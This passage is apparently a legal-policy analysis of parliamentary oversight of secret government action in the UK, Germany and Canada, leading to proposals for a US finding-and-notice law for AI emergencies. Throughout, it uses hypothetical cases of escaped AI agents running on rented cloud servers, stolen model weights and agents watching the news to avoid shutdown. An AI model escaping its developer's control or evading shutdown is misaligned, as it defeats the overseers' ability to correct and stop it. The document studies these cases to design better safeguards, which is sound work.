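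## Parliamentary oversight of secret action in the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada

A president who avoids the court by asking a cloud company to help voluntarily usually avoids Congress too, because such a request triggers no duty to report. In the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada, legislators mostly learn of secret government action afterwards, while judges or former judges approve some of it in advance.

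Oversight in the three countries can be compared by who learns of a secret action, whether they learn of it before or after it happens, what they can compel or stop, and whether the rules cover secret orders to domestic companies.

### United Kingdom

#### A committee that looks back

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members from both chambers of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them and Parliament appoints them. The ISC's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) lists the seven organisations the committee oversees, including the domestic security service MI5, the foreign intelligence service SIS (MI6), the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and parts of three government departments. Members routinely see highly classified material and are subject to the Official Secrets Act, according to Civil Service World's *Security watchdogs take aim at Cabinet Office*.

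No minister has to tell Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee about an operation in advance. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee can examine a particular operation only if the prime minister agrees that it is over and of significant national interest, if the prime minister asks the committee to examine it, or if the government volunteers the information. Ministers can refuse to hand over sensitive documents.

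In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen fighting for Islamic State in Syria. Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament 17 days later. When Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reported on the strike in 2017, it complained that ministers had refused to show it the key papers behind their decision. In the United States, the congressional leaders in the Gang of Eight should at least hear of a covert action before it starts.

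The prime minister must also clear the committee's reports before publication. The Institute for Government, a think tank, says a report on Russian influence in British politics, due in March 2019, came out only after that December's election. The delay seems to have been caused by the report's conclusions rather than a need to protect secrets.

The Intelligence and Security Committee's main complaint in 2025 was that the Cabinet Office controls the committee's staff, even though the committee oversees parts of the Cabinet Office. The committee objected that an oversight body should not "sit within, and be beholden to" an organisation it oversees (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). The American equivalent would be a House intelligence committee whose staff depended on the National Security Council for their budget.

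By December the Intelligence and Security Committee was saying that the situation had become "critical" (*ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice*, 2025). Its former chairman, Sir Julian Lewis, told the House of Commons in February 2026 that he could vouch for these concerns (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Mandelson*, 2026). In April the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the Cabinet Office had agreed to the increase in resources that the committee wanted (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026). More money will help with the workload, but it does not by itself make the staff independent.

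#### The minister and the judge

Judges provide the stronger British check. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency normally needs a "double lock" warrant to intercept messages or hack a device. A minister signs the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect.

In an urgent case, the minister can issue a warrant before the commissioner approves it, but the commissioner must rule within three working days. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, and the commissioner can order officials to destroy what they collected. In the United States, the government must apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court within seven days after emergency surveillance begins.

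These warrants are for obtaining information. To sabotage the foreign data centre running stolen model weights, British officers would more likely rely on section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which lets a minister shield them from liability under British law for acts abroad. A section 7 authorisation is the nearest British equivalent of a finding. It lapses after six months unless the minister renews it, whereas an American finding can last for decades. No judge approves these authorisations beforehand, but a judge-led inspectorate reviews them afterwards. The law doesn't require the minister to tell the ISC about them.

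#### Secret notices and the Apple case

British ministers can also give companies secret orders at home. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, describes one kind, the "technical capability notice", which compels a company to change its services so that the government can use its surveillance powers.

A "national security notice" is closer to the cut-off case. It can require a telecommunications operator to take steps to deal with an emergency, and the Act defines operators broadly enough to include many cloud companies. A British minister could probably use one to make those companies disconnect escaped AI agents, but not if the main purpose was something that needs a warrant, such as reading the developer's messages.

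A judicial commissioner must first approve both kinds of notice, and the Act's exception for urgent warrants does not cover them. A company that receives a notice may not reveal it without the minister's permission. The company can ask the minister to review the notice, and the minister must then consult a commissioner and a technical board. The ISC has no right to hear about any of this as it happens.

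Press reports in February 2025 said the British government had given Apple a technical capability notice demanding access to encrypted data in its cloud. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users that month without giving a reason. The Record notes that the law would have barred Apple from confirming that a notice was the cause.

Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to hide even the existence of the case and the names of the parties. The judges refused in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), published on 7 April after a private hearing.

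The tribunal then told the two sides to agree on "assumed facts", so that lawyers could argue most of the legal issues in public without the government confirming that the notice existed. It planned a seven-day hearing for early 2026, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

Apple's case never reached that hearing. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the government had withdrawn the notice and issued another aimed only at British users. The tribunal soon dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed. That challenge ended without a ruling on whether the notice was legal (Figueiredo, 2026, *Apple revives UK encryption fight with second legal challenge*). Apple sued again in 2026.

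A government acting on a pretext could exploit this by ordering the cloud companies to cut off a competitor, withdrawing the order just before a court rules, and then issuing a slightly different one. The competitor would have to start its case again each time while losing customers. A court can prevent this by agreeing to rule on a withdrawn order when the government has replaced it with a similar one.

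### Germany

#### The panel, the commission and the council

Germany's constitution requires the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to have a Parliamentary Oversight Panel for the intelligence services. The Bundestag set up the current panel with nine seats, as the governing parties proposed in *Einsetzung des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes* (2025).

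The government must inform the panel about the services' general work and about events of particular importance, but the statute sets no fixed deadline. The panel's formal powers of inquiry appear strong. According to the text kept by GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight, witnesses must answer completely and truthfully, the government must comply with the panel's requests without delay, and a permanent commissioner investigates on the panel's behalf. However, the government can withhold some material, for example to protect sources, and the panel cannot stop an operation.

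In Germany, a separate body, the G10 Commission, has long decided whether the intelligence services may monitor particular people's communications. It takes its name from Article 10 of the constitution, which protects private communications. Like a British judicial commissioner, it normally rules before the surveillance starts.

Neither body properly covered the surveillance of foreigners abroad by the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. On 19 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the BND's rules for this surveillance violated the constitution's protections for private communications and the press. The court held that German officials must respect these rights even when spying on foreigners abroad, and it required independent, court-like control. The federal government (Bundesregierung) responded with its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des BND-Gesetzes* (2021).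 The resulting law created the Independent Control Council, whose judicial members came from Germany's highest courts.

#### The new powers of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag voted to let the intelligence services act against threats as well as gather information about them. The vote was 309 to 190 with 71 abstentions, according to finanzen.at's *Geheimdienste erhalten mehr Befugnisse im Inland und Ausland* (2026). The BND will be able to disable the servers of state-backed hacking groups abroad. During a cyberattack, the domestic service, the BfV, will be able to divert or block data traffic and delete or falsify stored data, according to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026).

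The reform also strengthens the Control Council, which must approve active cyber measures before they start, according to cash.ch's *Mehr Macht und mehr Kontrolle für die Geheimdienste*, and will report to parliament and publish an annual report. The council also takes over the G10 Commission's role of giving prior approval, according to the Bundestag (2026). A German operation against a foreign server would therefore need permission from the council's former judges, whereas an American president can order one alone.

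The foreign data centre might still not qualify as a target. Schantz (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, a legal opinion on the July draft, explains that the BND could use its broader powers to act against threats only against a foreign power. A private company running stolen weights would not qualify unless a state was behind it. The procedure resembles a finding, since someone must first establish that a specific threat exists and the BND's president must then order the type and extent of the response. But the head of the agency that carries out the operation would sign the order, which loses much of the benefit of making the head of government take responsibility.

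Schantz, a former senior government official, also criticises the draft because the Control Council's remit covered the processing of personal data but not the legality of operations in general. Sabotaging a building's cooling system by hand, for example, might involve no personal data and so fall outside that remit.

He also considers a provision on automated defence irresponsible. The draft appeared to let an AI system decide whether a cyberattack was happening and respond by itself, deleting data or redirecting traffic. The government said this was technically necessary where other defences would not work. The council could at most approve such a system and its limits in advance, because the system would respond to individual attacks without human approval.

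#### A secret emergency that legislators must approve

The July draft proposed a power with no American equivalent. If war or a formal "state of tension" seemed imminent, the government could declare a "consent case" with the approval of a simple majority of the Oversight Panel, and would not have to publish the declaration. The BND would then be free of several normal safeguards, and the government could require companies to help.

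This would give a small group of legislators, meeting in secret, a veto. An earlier draft went further and left it to the panel to declare a special situation, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Vorsitzende des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums begrüßen Pläne zur Erweiterung der BND-Befugnisse* (2025).

Schantz objects that the governing parties could approve the emergency with their own votes. If all nine panel members voted, five votes would be enough, whereas a formal state of tension or defence needs a two-thirds majority of the Bundestag. He also thinks governments tend to prolong such states, and that the consent case has no basis in the constitution. His objection about votes seems the strongest. A panel that needed at least one opposition vote would be much harder for the government to control, and it could still meet within hours. The bill went through the cabinet and the Bundestag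 after he wrote, so the enacted version may differ from the one he criticised.

The new powers fit a domestic AI emergency poorly. The BfV can demand information from payment services and online platforms, but its power to intervene is meant for threats such as serious damage by foreign intelligence services. It can use that power only if the police cannot deal with the danger, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). The police would normally be responsible for dealing with AI agents that escaped from a German developer.

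Another law, which lets German security authorities redirect harmful traffic and read, change or delete data, may fit better. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, approved it on 20 November. Deutschlandfunk's *Sicherheitsbehörden erhalten mehr Befugnisse bei Cyberabwehr* (2026) describes it as a mandate for active cyber defence.

### Canada

#### Three permanent bodies

Canada divides oversight between legislators, experts and a retired judge. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), created in 2017, is made up of members of both chambers who hold security clearances. It reviews the security agencies' work and reports to the prime minister, who can have secret material removed before Parliament sees a report. A minister can block a review of an ongoing operation if the review would harm national security.

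Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), created in 2019, consists of appointed experts with a permanent staff. It can see almost anything the agencies hold, however highly classified, except cabinet secrets. It can criticise an operation but cannot stop it.

Some ministerial permissions for electronic spying and for defending computer networks take effect only if the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, approves them. Sabotage does not require the commissioner's approval. To disable the foreign data centre, Canada's signals intelligence agency would need the defence minister's permission and the foreign minister's consent, and NSIRA could examine the operation later.

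At home, Canada's security service needs a judge's warrant to disrupt a threat in a way that would otherwise break Canadian law. It must tell NSIRA afterwards.

#### The Emergencies Act

The closest thing in any of the three countries to a notice law for secret domestic orders is Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988. It was written for national emergencies in general, and its procedure, set out in the Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act*, works like this:

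1. The cabinet proclaims an emergency. Within seven sitting days it must put a motion to confirm the emergency before both chambers, with its reasons. If either chamber votes no, the emergency ends.
2. The cabinet can then make orders that it believes, on reasonable grounds, are necessary. It must normally lay each one before both chambers within two sitting days.
3. If an order is exempt from publication, the cabinet must instead send it to a Parliamentary Review Committee within two days. These are ordinary days, so a parliamentary recess does not extend them.
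4. The committee's members swear an oath of secrecy and consider the order in private. Within thirty days they can revoke or amend it by a vote of the committee alone.
5. The committee reports to Parliament at least every sixty days while the emergency lasts.
6. Within sixty days of the end of the emergency, the government must start an inquiry into why it declared the emergency and what it did. The inquiry's report must reach Parliament within 360 days of the end.

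Every party with at least twelve members in the House of Commons gets a seat on the committee, so the government cannot show a secret order only to its own supporters. Twenty members of the House or ten senators can force a debate on ending the emergency.

These rules address several complaints about the Gang of Eight. The committee receives the order itself rather than a briefing about it, the rules set a numerical deadline, and members who object can change what happens. In the pretext case, they could amend the order to return the developer's servers while an investigation continued.

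The Act has several weaknesses for AI emergencies. The cabinet can keep an order secret but not the emergency, because the proclamation has to describe what has gone wrong. Escaped agents that read the news would be warned before the companies disconnected them. The emergency must also fit one of the Act's four types. An accident that endangers life or property can count as a public welfare emergency, which lasts up to ninety days unless renewed, but nobody has tested whether software escaping from a company qualifies as such an accident.

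The deadline has a gap as well. If Parliament has not yet set up the committee, the two days begin only when it does.

#### The 2022 emergency

The government used the Act for the first time on 14 February 2022, when protesters with trucks were occupying central Ottawa and had blocked border crossings. Its orders banned some public assemblies and directed financial institutions to freeze assets and report transactions, according to a court challenge summarised in Canada Commons' *Court File No.: T-316-22* (2022). The government therefore gave emergency orders to private companies at home, but it published them.

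| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 February | The government declares the emergency |
| 21 February | The House of Commons confirms it by 185 votes to 151 |
| 23 February | The government ends it, and its orders lapse |
| 2–3 March | The House and Senate adopt the review committee's mandate |

The House voted within a week, after three days of debate. The ACLRC (2022), a civil liberties research centre in Alberta, notes that the governing Liberals had no majority and so needed the New Democratic Party's support. The review committee came too late to affect anything. The cabinet could have made a secret order on 15 February and waited until 5 March to send it to the committee. The order would have lapsed ten days before then, so the committee would have had nothing to revoke.

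Members of Parliament argued partly about who should chair the committee. In a debate republished by openparliament.ca, one member asked why the Conservatives would not give up the chair when the government was prepared to let two smaller opposition parties have it. Members of those two parties, the Bloc Québécois and the New Democrats, became joint chairs. That was good for the committee's independence, but Parliament could have settled the question years earlier.

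The committee then had to ask for documents. One of its joint chairs, Matthew Green, cited reports of numerous secret cabinet orders and moved to demand that every secret order connected with the protests be produced within thirty days, according to openparliament.ca. His motion does not show that the government made any secret orders under the Emergencies Act, and Canadian cabinets also make unpublished orders under other laws. Another motion sought the legal analysis behind the orders, including whether freezing accounts respected Canadians' constitutional rights, openparliament.ca records. Members of Congress have had the same difficulty getting legal opinions from the Justice Department.

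The mandatory inquiry concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the Act's legal standard for an emergency, but a Federal Court judge ruled in January 2024 that it had not. Both could assess the decision because the emergency was public and the government had given its reasons at the time. If the order had been secret, the case might never have reached a judge.

#### Secret orders to telecom companies

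Canada's government can invoke the Emergencies Act only in a national emergency, but it has also sought a power to give telecom companies secret orders without one. Parliament studied this power in Bill C-26, which lapsed in January 2025, and the government introduced a similar bill, C-8, that June.

As introduced, Bill C-8 let the industry minister order a telecom company to do, or stop doing, almost anything reasonably necessary to protect the network. An order could bar the company from serving a named customer and from revealing the order. The minister had to notify NSICOP and NSIRA of secret orders within 90 days.

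This would suit the cut-off case, because a minister could have the agents' servers disconnected from the network without any public proclamation. It would equally suit the pretext case, because a competitor could be offline for three months before NSICOP or NSIRA heard of the order, and neither could revoke it. That delay is hard to justify next to the two-day rule in the Emergencies Act, since sending both review bodies a copy of the order takes minutes.

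### The four countries compared

| Body | When it hears | What it can compel or stop | Does it cover secret orders to companies at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: intelligence committees or Gang of Eight | Normally before a covert action | It can object and the committees can request documents, but neither has a veto | No |
| United Kingdom: ISC | Mostly afterwards | It can ask for documents, which ministers can refuse | Only in later reviews |
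| United Kingdom: judicial commissioners | Before, or within three working days of an urgent warrant | They can block warrants and notices | Yes, for notices under the Investigatory Powers Act |
| Germany: Oversight Panel | No fixed deadline | It can demand answers and files, with exceptions | Only as part of the intelligence services' work |
| Germany: Control Council | Before the measures it must approve | It can block them | Only in part |
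| Canada: NSICOP and NSIRA | Afterwards | They can investigate but not stop anything | Within 90 days, under Bill C-8 as introduced |
| Canada: Emergencies Act committee | Within two days, if the committee exists | It can revoke or amend an unpublished order | Yes, during a declared emergency |

Of the four countries, the United States gives legislators the earliest notice of sabotage abroad. It gives them less notice of domestic orders than Canada does, and it has no requirement like Britain's that a judge approve a secret notice to a company.

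#### What depends on parliamentary government

A prime minister needs majority support in the lower house to stay in office. If legislators from the governing party oppose a secret order, they can threaten to remove the government, whereas Congress can remove a president only through impeachment. But members of the majority usually want their government to survive, so they may approve an order they doubt. In 2022, the Canadian government needed another party's votes, which gave that party more influence than an opposition party normally has.

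Congress could not copy the Canadian committee's power to revoke an order or the German panel's power to approve a secret emergency, because under *INS v. Chadha* a few legislators cannot control an executive decision by their own vote. Congress could get part of the same effect by making every emergency order expire after, say, thirty days unless Congress passed a law to extend it. The president would then need Congress's help to continue, as Reagan did when he wanted more money for the Contras.

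#### What could be copied

Neither the two-day deadline nor the duty to hand over the text of the order depends on a parliamentary system. Canada's deadline failed to start in 2022 because there was no committee to receive the order, so an American version should name the recipients in advance. Congress would have this problem only if it created a new body, since the intelligence committees already exist.

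A law on AI emergencies could also copy the requirement for a judge's prior approval. The British rule for notices is stricter than most American proposals because it has no exception for urgent cases. That may be too strict for AI agents spreading by the minute. The three-working-day rule for urgent warrants would be a safer model, though it could leave a developer offline for five days if the period included a weekend. Setting the limit in hours would avoid the weekend delay.

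A body like NSIRA could help legislators who cannot judge technical claims themselves. NSIRA has a permanent staff and a legal right to the agencies' records, so it does not have to assemble a team of cleared experts during a crisis. Congress would need to keep such a body's budget and staff out of White House control, or the body could have the same problem as the ISC.

The mandatory inquiry may be the easiest Canadian rule to adopt, because it neither delays the response nor requires anyone to reveal a secret during the emergency. A president who invented an emergency would know from the start that investigators would ask for the server logs within sixty days of its end. In Canada the cabinet sets up the inquiry into its own conduct, so an American law should let congressional leaders from both parties choose the investigators. It should also require the cloud companies to keep the logs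 until the inquiry ends.

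## The argument for a finding and notice law covering AI emergencies

In 2023, Ashley Deeks proposed that the president sign an "AI Determination" and report it to Congress for certain AI tools that the government itself uses. The rule would apply to tools that carry a significant risk of killing people, or a foreseeable risk of serious diplomatic or military damage if disclosed. Deeks also suggests banning any use that is highly likely to influence American politics, even by accident. The covert action law forbids only operations intended to have that influence, so a deepfake aimed at a foreign audience might be allowed under that law but banned under her proposal.

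Her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, is named for hard-to-explain AI systems used inside agencies whose work is secret. According to a review in Lawfare, she proposes reporting duties like those for covert action and risky cyber operations and, for certain AI decisions, a notice rule like the one in the War Powers Resolution. That resolution gives a president 48 hours to notify Congress after sending forces into hostilities, so copying its deadline would avoid another fight over the meaning of "in a timely fashion". A Just Security piece, also titled *The Double Black Box*, predicts that much of the work will still fall to the congressional committees that oversee the military, the intelligence agencies and diplomacy.

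Using this procedure for action against AI companies goes beyond her argument. She mainly wants officials to think carefully before they deploy a risky tool, and they usually have time to do so. An emergency order takes effect within hours and applies to a company that has constitutional rights. The president may also be lying about the emergency, and a procedure that improves decisions made in good faith may do little to prevent that.

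### Five premises

The extended argument has five premises:

1. Some AI emergencies need secret action.
2. A signed finding makes the president answerable for that action.
3. Having to notify Congress deters abuse.
4. The members who receive notice can tell abuse from need.
5. They can act in time.

If all five are true, a finding and notice law would check abuse of secret emergency power over AI.

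Announcing a shutdown in advance could warn AI agents that read the news. But a critic could say that an ordinary court order, sealed for a few hours, provides enough secrecy, since the agents presumably can't read sealed court files or attend classified briefings. If secrecy should last only while disclosure would defeat the action, the critic is mostly right about domestic emergencies, but not about sabotage abroad.

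A president who signs a bad order may face few personal consequences. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and signing a finding would almost certainly be one. A president in his second term also can't run again. The signature is still useful because it records what he approved and when. Officials who go beyond the finding, or who supply false facts for it, do not share his immunity, although he can pardon them.

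A notice requirement deters only a president who expects to comply with it. Reagan signed a finding on the Iran arms sales and kept it from Congress for ten months. Supporters can reply that notice does affect officials who follow the rules, since Snider reported that the CIA shapes its proposals to avoid the committees' likely objections. A fixed deadline would put some pressure on officials who don't follow the rules. Once it had passed, anyone who knew that Congress had not been told would know that the president had broken the law. Under the "timely fashion" standard, an honest official can always suppose that notice is still coming.

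The fourth premise is false on the first night if the members have only the finding, because the finding reads the same in the cut-off case and the pretext case. Someone has to read the logs to tell the two cases apart.

Members can do nothing but object privately before the servers go offline. But a committee notified within a day can still limit the damage by demanding the logs and pressing for the developer to get its servers back. The fifth premise is plausible if "in time" means before the developer goes bankrupt.

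A law that only copied the covert action statute would therefore create a useful record of an abusive order, but it probably wouldn't prevent one. To prevent one, Congress would have to involve an engineer who can read the logs and a judge who can refuse the order.

### Would the law legitimise secret power?

Even a carefully written law could do harm by giving presidents a power they now lack. Today, a president who secretly orders an American cloud company to disconnect a customer may have no statute authorizing the order, and the company can refuse. If Congress created a procedure for such orders, courts would probably treat it as permission to give them. Under Justice Jackson's framework, the president would then move from the category where his power is uncertain to the one where it is greatest.

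Recent history supports this worry, since Congress eventually passed laws that let much of the NSA's warrantless surveillance continue. Officials can also claim that the leaders they notified approved of an action, as Alberto Gonzales did after the disputed March 2004 briefing. In the pretext case, an official could truthfully tell a cloud company that the president had signed a finding and that leaders of Congress knew about it. An engineer on the night shift would probably take this to mean the order was lawful.

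Officials may also overuse the procedure simply because it exists. With a standard form and a duty lawyer available, they might order a shutdown when a call to the developer would have been enough.

The main reply is that the government already has secret power over AI companies, with fewer safeguards. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic was private until the company announced it. Just Security warned that unless the government considers broader AI safety rules, it may have to keep sending "one-off, private directives". Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

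This is a good argument for regulating secret orders, but not necessarily for authorising more of them. Congress could require a finding and notice whenever the government secretly restricts an AI company, and state that the law does not authorise the restriction itself. Notice alone would not give the government that authority. Truman notified Congress when he seized the steel mills, and the Supreme Court still ruled that he lacked the power to do so. The drawback of such a law is that cloud companies could refuse to help in a real emergency.

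Congress could instead grant a limited power and bar officials from using other powers for the same purpose. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would do this. Its emergency orders would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a developer's use of an advanced model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction imposed for that reason would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

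The law would replace several vague presidential powers with one defined power, which answers much of the objection. However, the exclusive-means clause depends on the government's reason for acting, so an official could avoid it by citing trade policy instead of catastrophic risk. Making a telephone request unenforceable would also achieve little, because nobody could enforce it anyway.

The worry about legitimacy is a strong reason not to pass a law that requires only a finding and notice for domestic emergencies. Such a law would make secret orders look legal without giving anyone outside the executive branch the power to refuse them. The worry is weaker if an order needs a judge's approval to last beyond the first day, though the law would still give future presidents a power that presidents lack today.

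### Could a president ignore it?

A president could also claim constitutional authority to disregard the law, as the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations did in disputes over late notice to Congress. Declaring the new procedure exclusive might not prevent this. Congress declared the 1978 surveillance law the exclusive means of conducting the wiretaps it covered, but George W. Bush bypassed it in 2001.

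A president acting against an American developer would have a weaker legal case than Reagan had over Iran, but that doesn't matter much if no court hears about the order until the developer has lost its customers.

The law therefore has to influence the cloud companies whose help the president needs, so it should protect them from customers' lawsuits only if they have a judge's order. This incentive has failed before. After customers sued telephone companies for helping with Bush's surveillance programme, Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity in 2008. A cloud company might expect the same treatment, and Congress can't stop a later Congress from granting it. A determined president with a willing company could probably still act without an order on the first night, but fixed deadlines and a duty to keep the logs would make it harder for him to continue over the next month.

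### Eight clauses for a stronger law

A stronger law for emergencies inside the United States could contain these clauses:

1. **A narrow trigger.** The president may act only against escaped AI agents or stolen model weights on American servers, and only if waiting for an ordinary hearing would risk serious harm. The law covers requests as well as orders, whichever official makes them. This limits secret action to emergencies that need it. A president who faced an unforeseen kind of danger would lose time finding another legal basis.

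2. **Named targets.** The finding lists the companies and accounts involved, and a named official vouches for each important fact. The president is then answerable for a particular order instead of a general policy. If the agents move to a new account, officials have to amend the list, which might take half an hour each time.

3. **Expiry.** The order ends after seven days unless a judge extends it, and after thirty days unless Congress passes a law to continue it. This gives other people time to act, because doing nothing ends the order. Officials may have to return to court while they are still searching for surviving agents.

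4. **Notice within 24 hours.** Both full intelligence committees receive the text of the order, a day sooner than Canada's two-day rule requires for secret emergency orders. The fixed deadline strengthens deterrence. More people will know the secret, but by then the servers will normally be offline, and dozens of engineers may know already.

5. **A judge's ruling.** A judge must approve the order before it takes effect, after hearing from a lawyer who argues for the developer. If that would take too long, the attorney general can act first and apply to the judge within 24 hours. Someone outside the executive branch can then stop the order in time. The hearing might take two or three hours, though officials can prepare the shutdown meanwhile. A dishonest president could use the emergency exception to get a day without review.

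6. **A cleared technical evaluator.** An engineer with no financial ties to the developer or its competitors reads the logs and tells both the judge and the committees what they show. This is the main way to make the fourth premise true. It adds a few people to the secret and perhaps an hour to the process.

7. **Notice to the company.** Officials tell the developer's chief executive within a day, by telephone or in person. A judge can delay this for up to seven days if, for example, the chief executive is a suspect. The developer has the strongest reason to expose a pretext and the records to do it. The cost is a greater risk that the news will reach surviving agents.

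8. **Publication.** Thirty days after the order, the government publishes what happened, who ordered it, which company it affected and the legal basis. It can keep its detection methods secret for longer. This makes the president answerable to voters as well as to people with security clearances, but it may encourage copycats or help surviving agents understand what happened.

Sabotage abroad needs different rules because warning a foreign company would defeat the operation, publication could provoke retaliation, and American judges have no familiar standard for approving sabotage. Congress could still add named targets, expiry dates, evaluators and the 24-hour deadline to the covert action law, and apply the same rules when the military carries out the operation.

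The clause on the evaluator would be the hardest to draft well. The *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (PolicyRisk, 2026), a bill by Senator Mark Warner, would require developers to give the National Security Agency their model weights at least 21 days before release. The NSA's engineers would then know the model before an emergency began. But the NSA works for the president, and in the pretext case his administration would already have a copy of the competitor's model.

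If a president would accept only some of these clauses, Congress should insist on the ones about the judge and notice to the company, because neither depends on legislators understanding AI or being willing to confront the president.

### Pending bills and White House plans

Two pending House bills would let the government order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. Both require notice to Congress, but neither gives the intelligence committees a specific right to it.

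| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Who in Congress hears | The committees on commerce and the judiciary | Congress as a whole |
| Deadline for notice | Three days | "Upon an order", with no number of hours or days |
| When the order ends | After 45 days if provisional, or 90 if final and not renewed | No set date |
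| When a court can review it | Generally only once there is a final order | On a petition within 60 days |
| Publication | Final orders, with redactions | Not required |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act already contains several of the eight clauses. Each emergency order must name the developer and model, and takes effect only when the developer receives it. The trigger is a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of incident, including a model evading its developer's control. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, independent verifiers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. But the section on emergency orders does not require the verifiers to warn Congress or a court when the Secretary acts on a danger they can't find.

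The law's biggest weakness is the provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The developer can ask the department for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary then has thirty days to decide. Until there is a final order, courts can hear only claims that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional.

A president could therefore shut down a competitor's model for up to 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend the evidence in court. But the bill prevents the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

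#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) usefully requires the company to preserve the model's weights and its records of what the system did. The company must also notify users as soon as practicable, which could warn escaped agents that are still watching the company's messages. If the company asks the Secretary to reconsider and gets no answer within five days, the request counts as denied.

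The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", such as deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it might therefore miss an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began during a test. Lieu, the bill's sponsor, wants the House to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January, but it was still in committee in late November. If he has to reintroduce it, he should have more influence over the agenda, because he will join the House Democratic leadership in January.

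#### Other bills

Capitol Releases describes a bill that would give the Commerce Department 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees after the most serious AI incidents. But the notice would cover what an AI system did, and the department might not have to disclose a secret government response.

In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block dangerous deployments of the most powerful models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

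The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would go much further. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until the department had staff and safety rules. A public, general pause would give officials less reason to use secret orders against individual developers, but it wouldn't help with agents that had already escaped.

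#### The accord and the task force

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), mentions no duty to notify Congress. The companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, but the accord does not restrain the government. It is voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the companies' promises into law.

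On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but the list does not include Congress.

The task force has until about 1 February 2027, or 120 days, to report. Under its charter, it is to review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents and recommend a stronger federal response "under existing authorities", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. If it follows the charter closely, it may recommend faster use of powers that don't require the president to tell Congress about each order.

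### The three cases under each law

| Case | Present law | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Stronger law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign data centre | A finding and notice, normally before the attack, unless the military does it | Probably no change, because the company stole the model instead of training it | A finding for one target with an expiry date, and notice to both full committees within a day |
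| Cut-off | The president can ask the cloud companies to act without telling Congress | Commerce can suspend the developer's use of the model, and committees hear within three days | A judge rules that night, and the committees and developer hear within a day |
| Pretext | The same request, and the developer may not know who made it | The developer knows at once but may wait 45 days or more for a court | The judge refuses the order, or ends it soon after the attorney general applies |

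The FRONTIER Act leaves a gap in the cut-off case because its orders bind only the developer and anyone who knowingly acts with it. A cloud company that unwittingly rented servers to escaped agents probably isn't acting with the developer. Commerce could therefore order the developer to stop using the model, and the escaped agents could still keep running. The stronger law avoids this gap because the judge's order names the cloud companies.

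In the foreign case, the stronger law would make it harder for a president to avoid the intelligence committees by using the military. An evaluator could also check whether the model in the building was stolen. But if the only evidence came from a secret source, the evaluator might have to trust the same agencies as everyone else.

The pretext case is harder if officials exaggerate a real fault instead of inventing one. Suppose two harmless agents have strayed onto rented servers and the president describes them as an attack on the electricity grid. The evaluator would find agents in the logs, so the judge couldn't dismiss the story. The judge could still limit the order to the two agents' accounts and leave the rest of the developer's business running.

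The president could also ask a friendly cloud company to suspend the competitor and blame a technical fault. That would break the stronger law, but the competitor might not find out. Congress could require a cloud company that suspends a customer to tell the customer within a day whether a federal official had asked for the suspension. If a judge had allowed officials to delay notice, the company could wait until the delay ended.
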